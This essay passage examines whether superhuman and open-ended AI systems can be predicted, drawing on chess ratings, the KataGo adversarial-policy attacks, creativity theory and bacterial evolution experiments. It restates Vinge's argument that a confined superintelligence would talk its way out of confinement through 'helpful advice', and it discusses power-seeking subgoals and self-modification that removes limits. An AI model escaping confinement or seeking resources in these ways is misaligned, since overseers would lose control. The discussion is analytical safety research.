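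The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted is a good reason to prepare for surprises, but not to prefer correction to prohibition. Neither a rule against a known harm nor a ban on some kind of research requires anyone to predict new knowledge, although people who ban research may have to guess what they are giving up.

Hughes and colleagues similarly cite Deutsch. They write that because of "the inherent unpredictability of knowledge creation", unforeseen safety problems may be unavoidable but also solvable as they arise, so open-ended systems should adapt to new risks and get stronger as a result. The unpredictability of knowledge supports the claim that such problems are unavoidable much better than the claim that they can be solved as they arise. If nobody can predict what people will discover, nobody can predict that they will discover the remedy in time. Deutsch's optimism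 doesn't fill this gap, because he holds that problems are soluble without claiming that anyone is bound to solve them.

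## Predicting the outcome without predicting the actions

Popper's proof concerned a predictor's own future results, and a related argument applies to predicting someone more capable than oneself. A beginner at chess can't always predict a grandmaster's next move, because a beginner who could would play just as well. But the beginner can predict who will win. If open-ended systems are similar, observers may be able to forecast what a system will achieve without knowing how.

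### Vinge's wall and Yudkowsky's chess games

The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vinge's Law*, an article from the online reference work Arbital, quotes his account of trying something similar. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do without being that clever. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended this to history, writing that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" and that people would have to discard their existing models once superhuman intelligence arrived.

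Yet in the same essay, Vinge argues that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Vinge doesn't say what the advice would be, but he predicts the escape based on the prisoners' goal and ability.

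Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, examined this kind of prediction in two essays. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asks what a weak chess player can mean by saying that former world champion Garry Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same next move for both, but would give a higher probability to the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov wins.

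His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same from a different starting point. He only needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that this is how all control systems work. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. The temperature stays stable because the thermostat adjusts the heating to keep it there.

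In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes creative unpredictability from randomness. Suppose he assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make in every chess position, and a computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, he would give the same forecast for the computer's move as for Kasparov's. Yet he would easily beat the computer and easily lose to Kasparov. A move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

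Strictly speaking, these beliefs are inconsistent. Multiplying the move probabilities along every possible game would give the chance of each final result, and the answer would be the same for both opponents. *Vingean uncertainty*, another Arbital article, explains that an observer can hold both beliefs only because nobody has the computing power to do this calculation. The forecast that Kasparov will win comes from knowing what he is trying to do and how often he has succeeded, not from forecasts of his moves. So being bad at predicting a system's steps is not good evidence of being bad at predicting its results.

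### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the first half of the chess example into an impossibility result. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

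Like Popper's proof, this one only rules out predicting *every* decision. The person must get at least one wrong, but the proof doesn't show how many or which ones. Even a weak player can be confident that Kasparov won't make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn. *Vingean uncertainty* also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best way to play. For example, nobody can be better at noughts and crosses than an adult who never loses.

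In chess, anyone who can predict a move can also play it, because both players see the same board. This inference from predicting a decision to being able to make it is weaker elsewhere. Someone might need a month to work out what a system will decide in a second, which would make them much slower than the system even if their predictions were always right. *Vinge's Law* mentions a similar point by the novelist Larry Niven, that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a system whose only advantage is speed. But a forecast that takes a month is useful in practice only if the observer knows the situation a month in advance.

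A more serious problem for the proof is that people can predict a system's decisions by running a copy of it. As with the soup of self-copying programs, anyone with the code and the seed can learn a chess program's next move this way without being any good at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this problem by saying that the designers of a superhuman chess program give up their ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". The proof fails without that qualification, and the qualified claim, though plausible, doesn't show what developers with computers can predict.

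The proof also doesn't extend to outcomes. Predicting that Kasparov will win doesn't enable a beginner to beat his opponents, so there is no contradiction. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that people may predict an overall outcome with some statistical confidence and that a large part of future safety research will be finding out what is predictable. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks people could at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possible futures.

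Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This assumes that showing a system to be safe requires predicting its actions. The interpreter with no network instructions is a counterexample for one kind of harm. He makes a better argument elsewhere in the paper, that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state and most of them are unsafe. Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport, but this doesn't tell him whether his friend will run a red light on the way. Knowing an agent's goal helps much more in forecasting whether the agent will achieve it than in forecasting side effects, which are often what a safety assessment is about.

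### Forecasting results from ratings

Chess federations make outcome forecasts with the *Elo system*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It gives each player one number, which rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has rating *R*_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. If A's rating is 400 points higher, this is 1/(1 + 1/10) = 10/11, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, A would score about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

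After each game, the rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score and *K* is a constant. With *K* = 20, a favourite with a 400-point advantage gains 1.8 points for a win and loses 18.2 for a defeat. If the favourite scores 10/11 on average, as expected, the gains and losses cancel out and the rating stays about the same.

Like the Go oracle that Hughes and colleagues imagined, the formula predicts results without using any information about moves. Predicting the moves is far harder. An observer with a 50% chance of guessing each of the favourite's moves has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row.

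AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, shows how a system's individual moves can be hard to predict even when it usually wins. In the second game, in March 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1.

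AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol was predictable only to someone with an up-to-date rating of the system. Lee had expected to win easily, and the public evidence supported him. AlphaGo's only published match was its 5–0 victory the previous October over Fan Hui, a much weaker professional. Its developer, DeepMind, later rated the version that beat Fan at 3,144 and the version that beat Lee at 3,739. That gap gives the newer version an expected score of about 0.97 against the older one. Ratings go out of date quickly when a system is still learning, so an observer has to keep testing it or extrapolate its learning curve.

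### When the record is misleading

Forecasts like these depend on four conditions:

- The observer knows the agent's goal.
- The agent pursues that goal competently. A rating is a poor guide to a player who has taken a bribe to lose.
- The arena is closed, so that only moves within the rules can affect the result. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.
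- There is a record of comparable contests.

The last condition can fail even when the others hold. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human. The researchers trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When choosing a move, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict the reply.

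Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how much the program searches. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically over 99% for most of a losing game, often until one move before the capture.

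Most amateurs could beat the adversaries at Go. A score of 97.3% against KataGo corresponds to a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, while losing to amateurs corresponds to a rating far below it. No single rating can represent both results, because Elo ratings rest on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat a weak one. That assumption works well enough for ordinary players but fails for an opponent trained to exploit one particular program.

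The adversary is also a practical example of predicting a stronger player by consulting a copy of it. Wang and colleagues tried a version that simulated KataGo's whole search. Even this could not predict every move, because the search is partly random, and it multiplied the adversary's computation by the number of visits KataGo used. A method that used KataGo's network without the search needed less computation and was enough to win.

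People could exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019. KataGo's long record of victories was a good guide to how it would do against people who played normally, but a poor guide to how it would do against someone looking for a flaw.

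KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but further training produced new adversaries that could beat the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and tried defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table gives the win rates of new adversaries against each defence.

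| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, a different adversary | 512 | 81% |

Training the last adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a *vision transformer*, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never learn about a weakness they share.

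The defences made attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. But by 2024 the more reliable forecast was that a new attacker would succeed, because every defence Tseng and colleagues tested had lost to a newly trained adversary. Nobody could predict the next attack in detail, though most of the successful ones were variations on the ring.

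### Systems without a fixed goal

In chess and Go, the rules define what counts as winning, so an observer knows which final positions to give a high probability. Novelty search has no such target. An observer can predict that it will find behaviour unlike what is in its archive, but that only restates how the method works. POET's walkers do have rewards, so an observer might forecast that one will improve on its current course, but can't tell from this which courses POET will invent or where the whole process will end up. The contrast Sheth and colleagues draw with ordinary reinforcement learning matters mainly for this reason.

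The outcome is harder still to predict when a system can change its goals. Suppose the driver has a 1% chance of choosing a new destination at every junction. After 50 junctions, there is only about a 60% chance that the car is still heading for the original airport, however good the driver is. Skill makes the forecast more reliable only while the goal stays the same. Once the goal changes, a more capable driver is more likely to reach a place the passenger didn't expect.

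Someone might try to predict the goals themselves. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that the world after superintelligence might settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each the best possible according to values that influential people hold when the first superintelligence appears. Knowing those values would then be enough to predict roughly where things will end up, provided the creators succeed in passing on their values and those values persist. Ecoffet and colleagues' example of birth control is a reason to doubt that these conditions would hold.

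An observer can also look for goals that would be useful to almost any agent. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could recognise it as an efficient way of moving energy without knowing what the energy was for. Similarly, an observer might predict that a capable system will try to acquire energy or computing power whatever its final aim. This forecast is weaker than "Kasparov will win" because it identifies a probable intermediate goal but not the outcome. It also assumes that the system plans towards some goal, which random mutation in an evolutionary search does not do.

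An AI system that designs its successor faces the same problem as a human observer, because it has to approve the design without knowing everything the successor will do. In *tiling agents theory*, which studies this problem, the designer reasons about the successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every action it takes will meet this condition". Such a statement could still hold if the successor's goals changed, as long as its proof didn't depend on those goals. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, the theory is at an early stage.

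## Whether the space of possible outputs can be described in advance

An observer can be certain that the interpreter's programs will never use a network and that a chess program will never knock over the board, because the rules describe in advance everything either can do. But some writers on creativity and evolution hold that the most creative systems change what is possible as they go, so a description written at the start would not cover what comes later.

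### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden set out the best-known version of this idea in *The Creative Mind* (1990). As *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) explains, *combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in new ways. *Exploratory* creativity searches a *conceptual space*, the set of possibilities that a field's rules allow. *Transformational* creativity changes those rules so that they allow ideas they used to exclude. A composer who writes a new chorale in the style of Bach is exploring. Boden's main example of transformation is August Kekulé's proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring, which broke with the assumption that carbon atoms form only chains.

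Boden did not specify exactly how the rules define the space. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, proposed a formal version with four parts:

- The *universe* U contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished, including the empty one.
- The rules R score each concept from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the field. The conceptual space C consists of the concepts that score at least 0.5.
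- The rules T describe how a particular creator searches. They take the concepts found so far and produce the next ones to consider.
- The rules E score how valuable a concept is.

For limericks, the universe U might contain every possible text, and the rules R would require five lines with the right rhymes. One poet's search method T might be to change one word at a time and keep the funnier version. Wiggins separates R from T because people can share the rules of a field and differ in technique. An expert organist and a struggling student both know what counts as Bach-style harmony, but only the organist can produce it on sight.

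The separation also shows that the rules of a field are a poor guide to what a system will produce. The poet's method may never reach some perfectly good limericks. It may also leave the conceptual space, if changing a word spoils the rhyme. Wiggins calls this *aberration*, and the result may be worthless or the start of something better. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) adds that hard constraints limit some searches, while biases keep others away from regions they could enter. If a certain kind of design hasn't appeared after a month of evolutionary search, its absence alone doesn't show whether a constraint or a bias is responsible.

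### Transformation as exploration one level up

Wiggins treats transformation as a change to R, T or both. Since people can write these rules in some language, the possible rule sets form a space that a system can search. This search needs its own rules for which rule sets are acceptable, how to move between them and which are valuable. For Wiggins, a new rule set is valuable if it lets the system find at least one new concept that scores well under the old E. Transformation is then exploratory creativity at a higher level, as the computer scientist Alan Bundy had suggested informally.

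One objection is that transformation is no longer a separate kind of creativity. Wiggins accepts that the boundary between transformation and exploration is ill-defined. Changing the rules may add only one dull concept to the space, while exploration may reach something important that is extremely hard to find. He keeps the distinction because a creator who deliberately changes the rules must be partly aware of them, and he classes lucky accidents as serendipity.

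What the universe contains matters a great deal for safety. Wiggins's U includes everything conceivable, so it excludes nothing. *A closer look at creativity as search* (Ritchie, 2012) gives each system a narrower set of possibilities, P, such as all grids of coloured pixels or all finite sequences of words and punctuation. The higher-level search then ranges over combinations of an acceptability rating, a value rating and a search method, all defined on the same P. If P contains only grids of pixels, the system will still produce only grids of pixels however often it changes its ratings and search method. Limits set by P therefore survive every transformation, unlike limits set by R or T, which the system can change.

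*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes a method for language models that separates a problem's fixed requirements from assumptions that may change. If the problem is to design a bridge, the load it must carry might be fixed and the use of steel an assumption. The model first generates altered assumptions and then generates solutions under them. The method discards alterations that change the task or do not lead to meaningfully different solutions. The same model produces the text in both stages, so the set of possible outputs does not change, although the method may make some of them much more likely.

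The possible outputs of the Darwin Gödel Machine are harder to describe in advance. It rewrites its own tools and ways of working, which changes T in Wiggins's terms, while its benchmark, which corresponds to E, stays the same. Its programs are finite strings of characters, so the set of possible programs is easy to define. But the programs run commands, and the set that matters for safety contains every state those commands could produce in the computer and anything connected to it.

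In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) argue that living things modify themselves in ways that conventional mathematics struggles to model. They would like algorithms to have still more levels of rules, so that they can change the rules by which their rules change. But on an ordinary computer, the processor's instructions stay the same no matter how many levels of rules a program rewrites. Extra levels affect which outputs the program reaches, but the machine can still do only what some sequence of those instructions does.

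### When the observer's description has to change

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, classify novelty by whether it fits an observer's existing description of a system. The observer's *model* lists the kinds of thing in the system and how they can vary, and the *metamodel* contains the concepts from which the observer builds models. *Variation* is a change that the model already covers, *innovation* requires a new model built from the same concepts, and *emergence* requires a new concept. Taylor (2019), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, renames the three types and illustrates them with simulated creatures.

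| Banzhaf and colleagues' term | Taylor's term | What the observer must change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Exploratory novelty | Nothing | Limbs of a new length |
| Innovation | Expansive novelty | The model | Legs, where creatures had only moved like snakes |
| Emergence | Transformational novelty | The metamodel | Flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

Taylor considers his terms close to Boden's three kinds of creativity, but the match is loose. For example, he counts new combinations of existing parts as exploratory, whereas Boden puts them in a separate category.

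The type of novelty depends on the observer's model. Banzhaf and colleagues note that the appearance of a new species would not count as a change of model for an observer whose model already included that species. They also distinguish a scientific model, which describes what a running program does, from an engineering model, which specifies the program. An observer who had described the soup of self-copying programs as random strings would need a new concept when the first program began to copy itself. The engineering model would not need to change, because a self-copying program is another string of the same length and is subject to the same step limit. Having to revise even the basic concepts of a scientific model is therefore not evidence that the system has exceeded a limit in its engineering model.

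Banzhaf and colleagues count a system as open-ended only if it keeps producing innovation or emergence. Taylor also counts systems that produce endless variation, because a fixed and finite space can be too large for evolution to visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe.

An observer can calculate limits on emergence even without being able to imagine what would emerge. If each new level of organisation combines *m* things from the level below, without sharing parts, one thing at level *k* contains *m*^*k* basic parts. In a soup of 131,072 programs, organisms that formed by repeated pairing could reach at most 17 levels, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072.

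### Functions that nobody can list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody can state in advance, or *prestate*, the functions that living things will evolve. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any animal flew with them. A biologist listing the functions of those early feathers would have had no reason to include flight. On Kauffman's view, the set of possible functions is itself unknown and keeps changing, so nobody can assign probabilities to all of them.

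Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, apply this to AI and hold that present systems are "to some extent, unpredictable but not unprestatable". A language model may surprise its users, but its space of possible outputs does not evolve as the biosphere's does. They find examples of unprestatable novelty in the biosphere and in human art, and conclude that this difference limits what AI systems can do.

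The argument that an AI system's possible outputs can be listed in advance, while the biosphere's possibilities cannot, rests on different standards for the two cases. Kauffman's claim that the biosphere is unprestatable, meaning that its possibilities can't be described in advance, concerns functions such as flight. A physicist could in principle describe every arrangement of a given number of atoms in a given volume, to any chosen precision. That description would include the first flying dinosaur without identifying it as something that flies. A list of every possible text also leaves out functions, because it doesn't specify what readers could do with each text. By Kauffman's standard, the uses of an AI system's outputs may be unprestatable too, so a list of possible outputs may not be enough to bound the system.

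A defender could reply that organisms create their own functions, while a text gets its functions from the people who use it. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) draws a similar contrast between tools such as hammers and thermostats, whose purpose comes from a user or designer, and organisms, whose parts help keep the organism going. The paper reserves "open-endedness" for systems that rebuild their own possibilities, including what they can sense, how they can act and what counts as success for them. It presents this as a research programme with provisional tests, starting from a theory of organisms that make and maintain their own parts. It gives no direct reason to include or exclude a program running on someone else's computer.

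The reply may show that an AI system is not the source of the new functions, but this hardly matters to a risk assessor. A text that helps someone make a poison is dangerous whether its function comes from the model or the reader.

### A complete list that excludes almost nothing

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts exactly 100 tokens long is

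50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The set of possible 100-token outputs is finite, and a short program could print all of it, given far more time than the universe has existed. In that sense, anyone can describe the model's possible outputs in advance. But the list contains every dangerous instruction that fits into 100 tokens and every harmless paragraph of that length, and longer instructions appear in pieces. The description rules out almost nothing except texts of other lengths and outputs that aren't text.

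Shrinking the list of possible outputs doesn't necessarily help. If a developer bans 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens, only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the possible 100-token texts remain. But that is still about 10⁴⁶⁹ texts, and 49,000 tokens are enough to paraphrase nearly anything. Sampling methods can make many texts improbable or impossible for a given model, but they don't identify the harmful ones either.

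Helping someone make a poison doesn't require any particular token or set of tokens, and this is a bigger problem than the size of the space. The interpreter's programs were also far too numerous to inspect, but the description still excluded network use, because that requires a particular instruction.

Harm does not require a transformation either. A gene sequence is written in a four-letter alphabet, so biologists can already describe every sequence of a given length. A system that found a dangerous one would only be exploring, in Boden's sense, a space whose rules were already known.

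### What POET's courses could contain

POET's courses formed a much narrower space. The program described each course with a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps, and each number had a maximum. By setting the maximum stump height, an operator could ensure that no walker would ever face a taller one, without having to predict which courses POET would invent or in what order.

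Hughes and colleagues regard this encoding as the main limit on POET's open-endedness. Enhanced POET, published by the same developers in 2020, replaces the numbers with small evolving neural networks. Each network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, so courses can have shapes that nobody listed in advance.

After this change, the encoding no longer limits stumps, because "stump" is no longer one of its terms. An operator who wants such a limit has to add it, for example by rejecting any course where the ground rises too steeply. The encoding still excludes overhangs, tunnels, moving ground and water, because the network returns only a single height for each position.

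Researchers who want open-endedness have a reason to keep widening such encodings. Hughes and colleagues cite a condition from Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley that a system's way of representing its products should not limit how complex they can become. Taken literally, this condition forbids a maximum size but still lets an encoding exclude some features, so an encoding could allow courses of any length but no tunnels.

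### Models that learn from fixed data

Hughes and colleagues exclude language models trained on fixed data for much the same reason that they exclude the television showing uniform noise. The patterns in the data must be learnable, because the model learned them. Once an observer has learned them all too, the model's later outputs don't become any harder to predict, so the model doesn't meet the novelty requirement.

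This claim concerns an observer's predictions, and a finite list of outputs would not be enough to establish it. The switch that flips at random has only two outputs and still meets their conditions.

The observer in the argument is also very capable, because modelling the whole dataset is roughly what the language model itself does, and no person could do it. Hughes and colleagues compare the situation to someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles, who learns new things until memory is full and then starts to forget the earlier articles that made the later ones understandable. They accept that a model may seem open-ended to people across a broad enough subject, but say its limits show when the focus is narrower, as in tasks that require planning.

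Hughes and colleagues also have two reservations. The first is that developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including some from the models' own interactions, so the dataset isn't really fixed. The second is that a model's output depends on its *context*, the text it receives before answering. They write that this breaks the logic of their argument, because a model could in principle keep recombining ideas in its context if something outside the model checked which combinations were valid.

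The reservation about context is a large one, because a system that never changes can still produce new outputs when it receives new inputs. A pocket calculator gives new answers as long as someone enters new sums. Similarly, if a frozen language model reads the results of experiments and proposes the next one, an observer who has mastered its training data still has to predict what the experiments will find. The claim therefore holds best for a model that generates text without receiving new information, and is of little use for predicting what the same model will do in a laboratory. Even where the claim holds, it doesn't imply that the outputs are safe, since an observer who has learned exactly how often a model produces dangerous instructions is no longer surprised by them.

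### Systems that extend their own rules

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, claim that a system with a fixed design, a fixed starting state and fixed rules of change cannot generate irreducible new information. The claim holds for a closed, deterministic program because anyone can reproduce its whole history from the program, the starting state and the number of steps, so the history contains little more information than those three. It does not hold for a program that receives data or random numbers from outside, unless the starting state is defined to include them.

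Even where the claim holds, it does little to limit what an observer will see. A run of the soup contains almost no information beyond its code, its seed and its length, but people still had to run it to find the self-copying programs.

Hegelich and colleagues propose that a system should go beyond this limit by repeatedly replacing its own framework. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, if an algorithm can list them, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. They require each new framework to preserve the valid reasoning of its predecessor and settle at least one statement that the predecessor could not. The theorem concerns formal proof, and they describe their use of it as an engineering heuristic, so it doesn't establish that a language model or a robot has to develop in this way.

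A system's possible successors can sometimes be described in advance even when its axioms don't determine which one it will adopt. If the axioms leave a statement G undecided, anyone can write down two successors beforehand, one that adds G as an axiom and one that adds its negation. Successors that introduce new terms are much harder to list in a useful way, though each is still a finite text.

Hegelich and colleagues contrast their proposal with Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving, from its original axioms, that the change is useful. They object that the machine never gets beyond what those axioms imply, but this limit helps an engineer who needs guarantees. If the original definition of "useful" gives no value to any change that removes a step limit, and the axioms are true of the machine, then the machine will never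 make such a change. Hegelich and colleagues accept that a new framework in their own proposal may introduce inconsistencies. In ordinary logic, inconsistent axioms prove every statement, so the system could prove that it is still within its limits when it is not.

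## Whether repeated runs arrive at the same results

It may not be possible to make a useful list of everything a system could produce, but anyone who can run the system more than once can compare the results. If the runs end in similar places, an observer can forecast where the next one will end without knowing how it will get there. Ecoffet and colleagues hoped for this when they wrote about attractors in open-ended search. They suggested looking at biology, where researchers have argued for decades about whether evolution would repeat itself.

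### Replaying life's tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life like a tape to some point in the distant past, erasing everything after it, and letting it run again. If every replay looked like the original, then what happened more or less had to happen. Gould expected the replays to differ radically, and doubted that anything like human beings would evolve again in a million replays. He drew on the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 500 million years old. As *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* explains, Gould thought that the lineages from that period might have survived because of accidents, such as environmental catastrophes, rather than better anatomy.

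Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, reached the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, he compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean. He argued that life on Earth has a finite set of niches, and that the problems they pose have a finite number of engineering solutions. If he is right, separate lineages should often arrive at the same solution, which biologists call *convergence*. Biologists have found many examples. Sabre teeth evolved independently at least five times, and *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* points out that bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a motor that drives a whip-like tail.

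Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, accept that convergence is more common than most biologists would have guessed two decades earlier, but they doubt that lists of examples can settle the argument. Nobody knows how many lineages faced the same conditions as the sabre-toothed cats without evolving sabre teeth, so nobody can calculate how often those conditions produce them. Critics of convergence can also list types that evolved only once, such as elephants, octopuses and chameleons.

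Whether two results count as the same also depends on how an observer describes them. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both find grubs inside dead wood and dig them out. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, and the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, flexible finger. A prediction that some animal would evolve to eat the grubs would have been right in both cases, but a prediction that the animal would have a beak would have been wrong about the aye-aye.

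### Chance and dependence on history

Part of the disagreement comes from the word *contingency*, which Gould never formally defined. Blount and colleagues find two meanings in his work. One is chance, which lets runs that begin in the same state under the same conditions end differently. The other is dependence on history, in which an outcome requires particular earlier events that need not have happened. Chance limits forecasts even for an observer who knows everything about the present state, while dependence on history can improve the forecasts of an observer who knows that history.

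Evolution depends on history because mutations interact. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if mutations affected fitness independently, earlier ones would make no difference to later ones. But some mutations help only organisms that already carry certain others. This dependence can still produce very regular results. If mutation B is useful only after mutation A, and nearly every population acquires A, then B depends on history but is easy to predict. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both parallel evolution and frequent contingency in the same bacteria.

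### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best-known experiment on repeatability began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. As Blount (2011) describes in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose every day, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.64 doublings. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive. The populations live in the same conditions and never mix, so the differences between them come from which mutations happened to occur and survive.

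The populations resemble each other closely in some ways and much less in others. The fitness figures below come from *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, and the rest from Blount's dissertation and the 2018 review.

| What researchers compared | Result across the twelve populations |
|---|---|
| Fitness relative to the ancestor | Up about 70% in a typical population over 50,000 generations, with a few percent between typical pairs |
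| Cell size | Larger in all twelve |
| Ability to use the sugar ribose | Lost in all twelve |
| Which genes changed | At least three genes changed in all twelve |
| The exact mutations in those genes | Rarely the same |
| Mutation rate | Much higher in six |
| Ability to grow on citrate when oxygen is present | Gained by one |

The LTEE, the experiment's website, suggests that fitness is so regular because it sums the effects of the underlying changes. Many different mutations help a bacterium compete for glucose, and all of them add to its total fitness. Similarly, the share of black cells under rule 30 was predictable although the individual cells were not.

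Populations that are equally fit in one environment may differ in another. After 2,000 generations on glucose, the populations' changes in fitness varied about a hundred times as much on two other sugars, maltose and lactose, as on glucose. The populations had not been selected for growth on those sugars, so mutations that were equally good on glucose could have quite different side effects. For the same reason, two runs of an AI system that reach the same benchmark score may behave differently on tasks outside the benchmark.

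### Separating adaptation, chance and history

In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues measured the effects of adaptation, chance and history separately. They took a clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each. All 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose. Adaptation is the change in the average of all the populations. Chance accounts for the differences between the three populations founded from the same clone, which began identical. History accounts for any remaining differences between the twelve groups of three.

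For example, suppose one founding clone has a fitness of 0.7 on maltose and another has 1.1, for an average of 0.9. After 1,000 generations, the three populations in the first clone's family have fitnesses of 1.15, 1.20 and 1.25, and the three in the second's have 1.20, 1.25 and 1.30. The overall average is 1.225, so adaptation has added 0.325. The gap between the average fitness of the two families has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.05. That is no larger than the gap between neighbouring populations within a family, so chance alone could explain it.

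When Travisano and colleagues first grew the clones on maltose, the clones varied greatly in fitness, but their descendants' fitness rapidly converged. Chance and history had a stronger influence on cell size, which is less closely related to fitness.

Later experiments have often found the same split between fitness and its causes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that history affected the genes of evolving viruses but not their measured traits. However, selection does not always remove the effects of history. Blount and colleagues conclude from several such experiments that populations converge less when they have spent longer apart or evolved in more different environments. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports a case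 in which history restricted how *E. coli* diversified.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

The liquid in Lenski's flasks contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists partly define the species by this inability. But citrate users appeared in one of the twelve populations after about 31,000 generations. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that they made up 0.5% of that population at generation 31,500 and 19% a thousand generations later. The population eventually grew several times larger. None of the other eleven had gained the ability after more than 65,000 generations.

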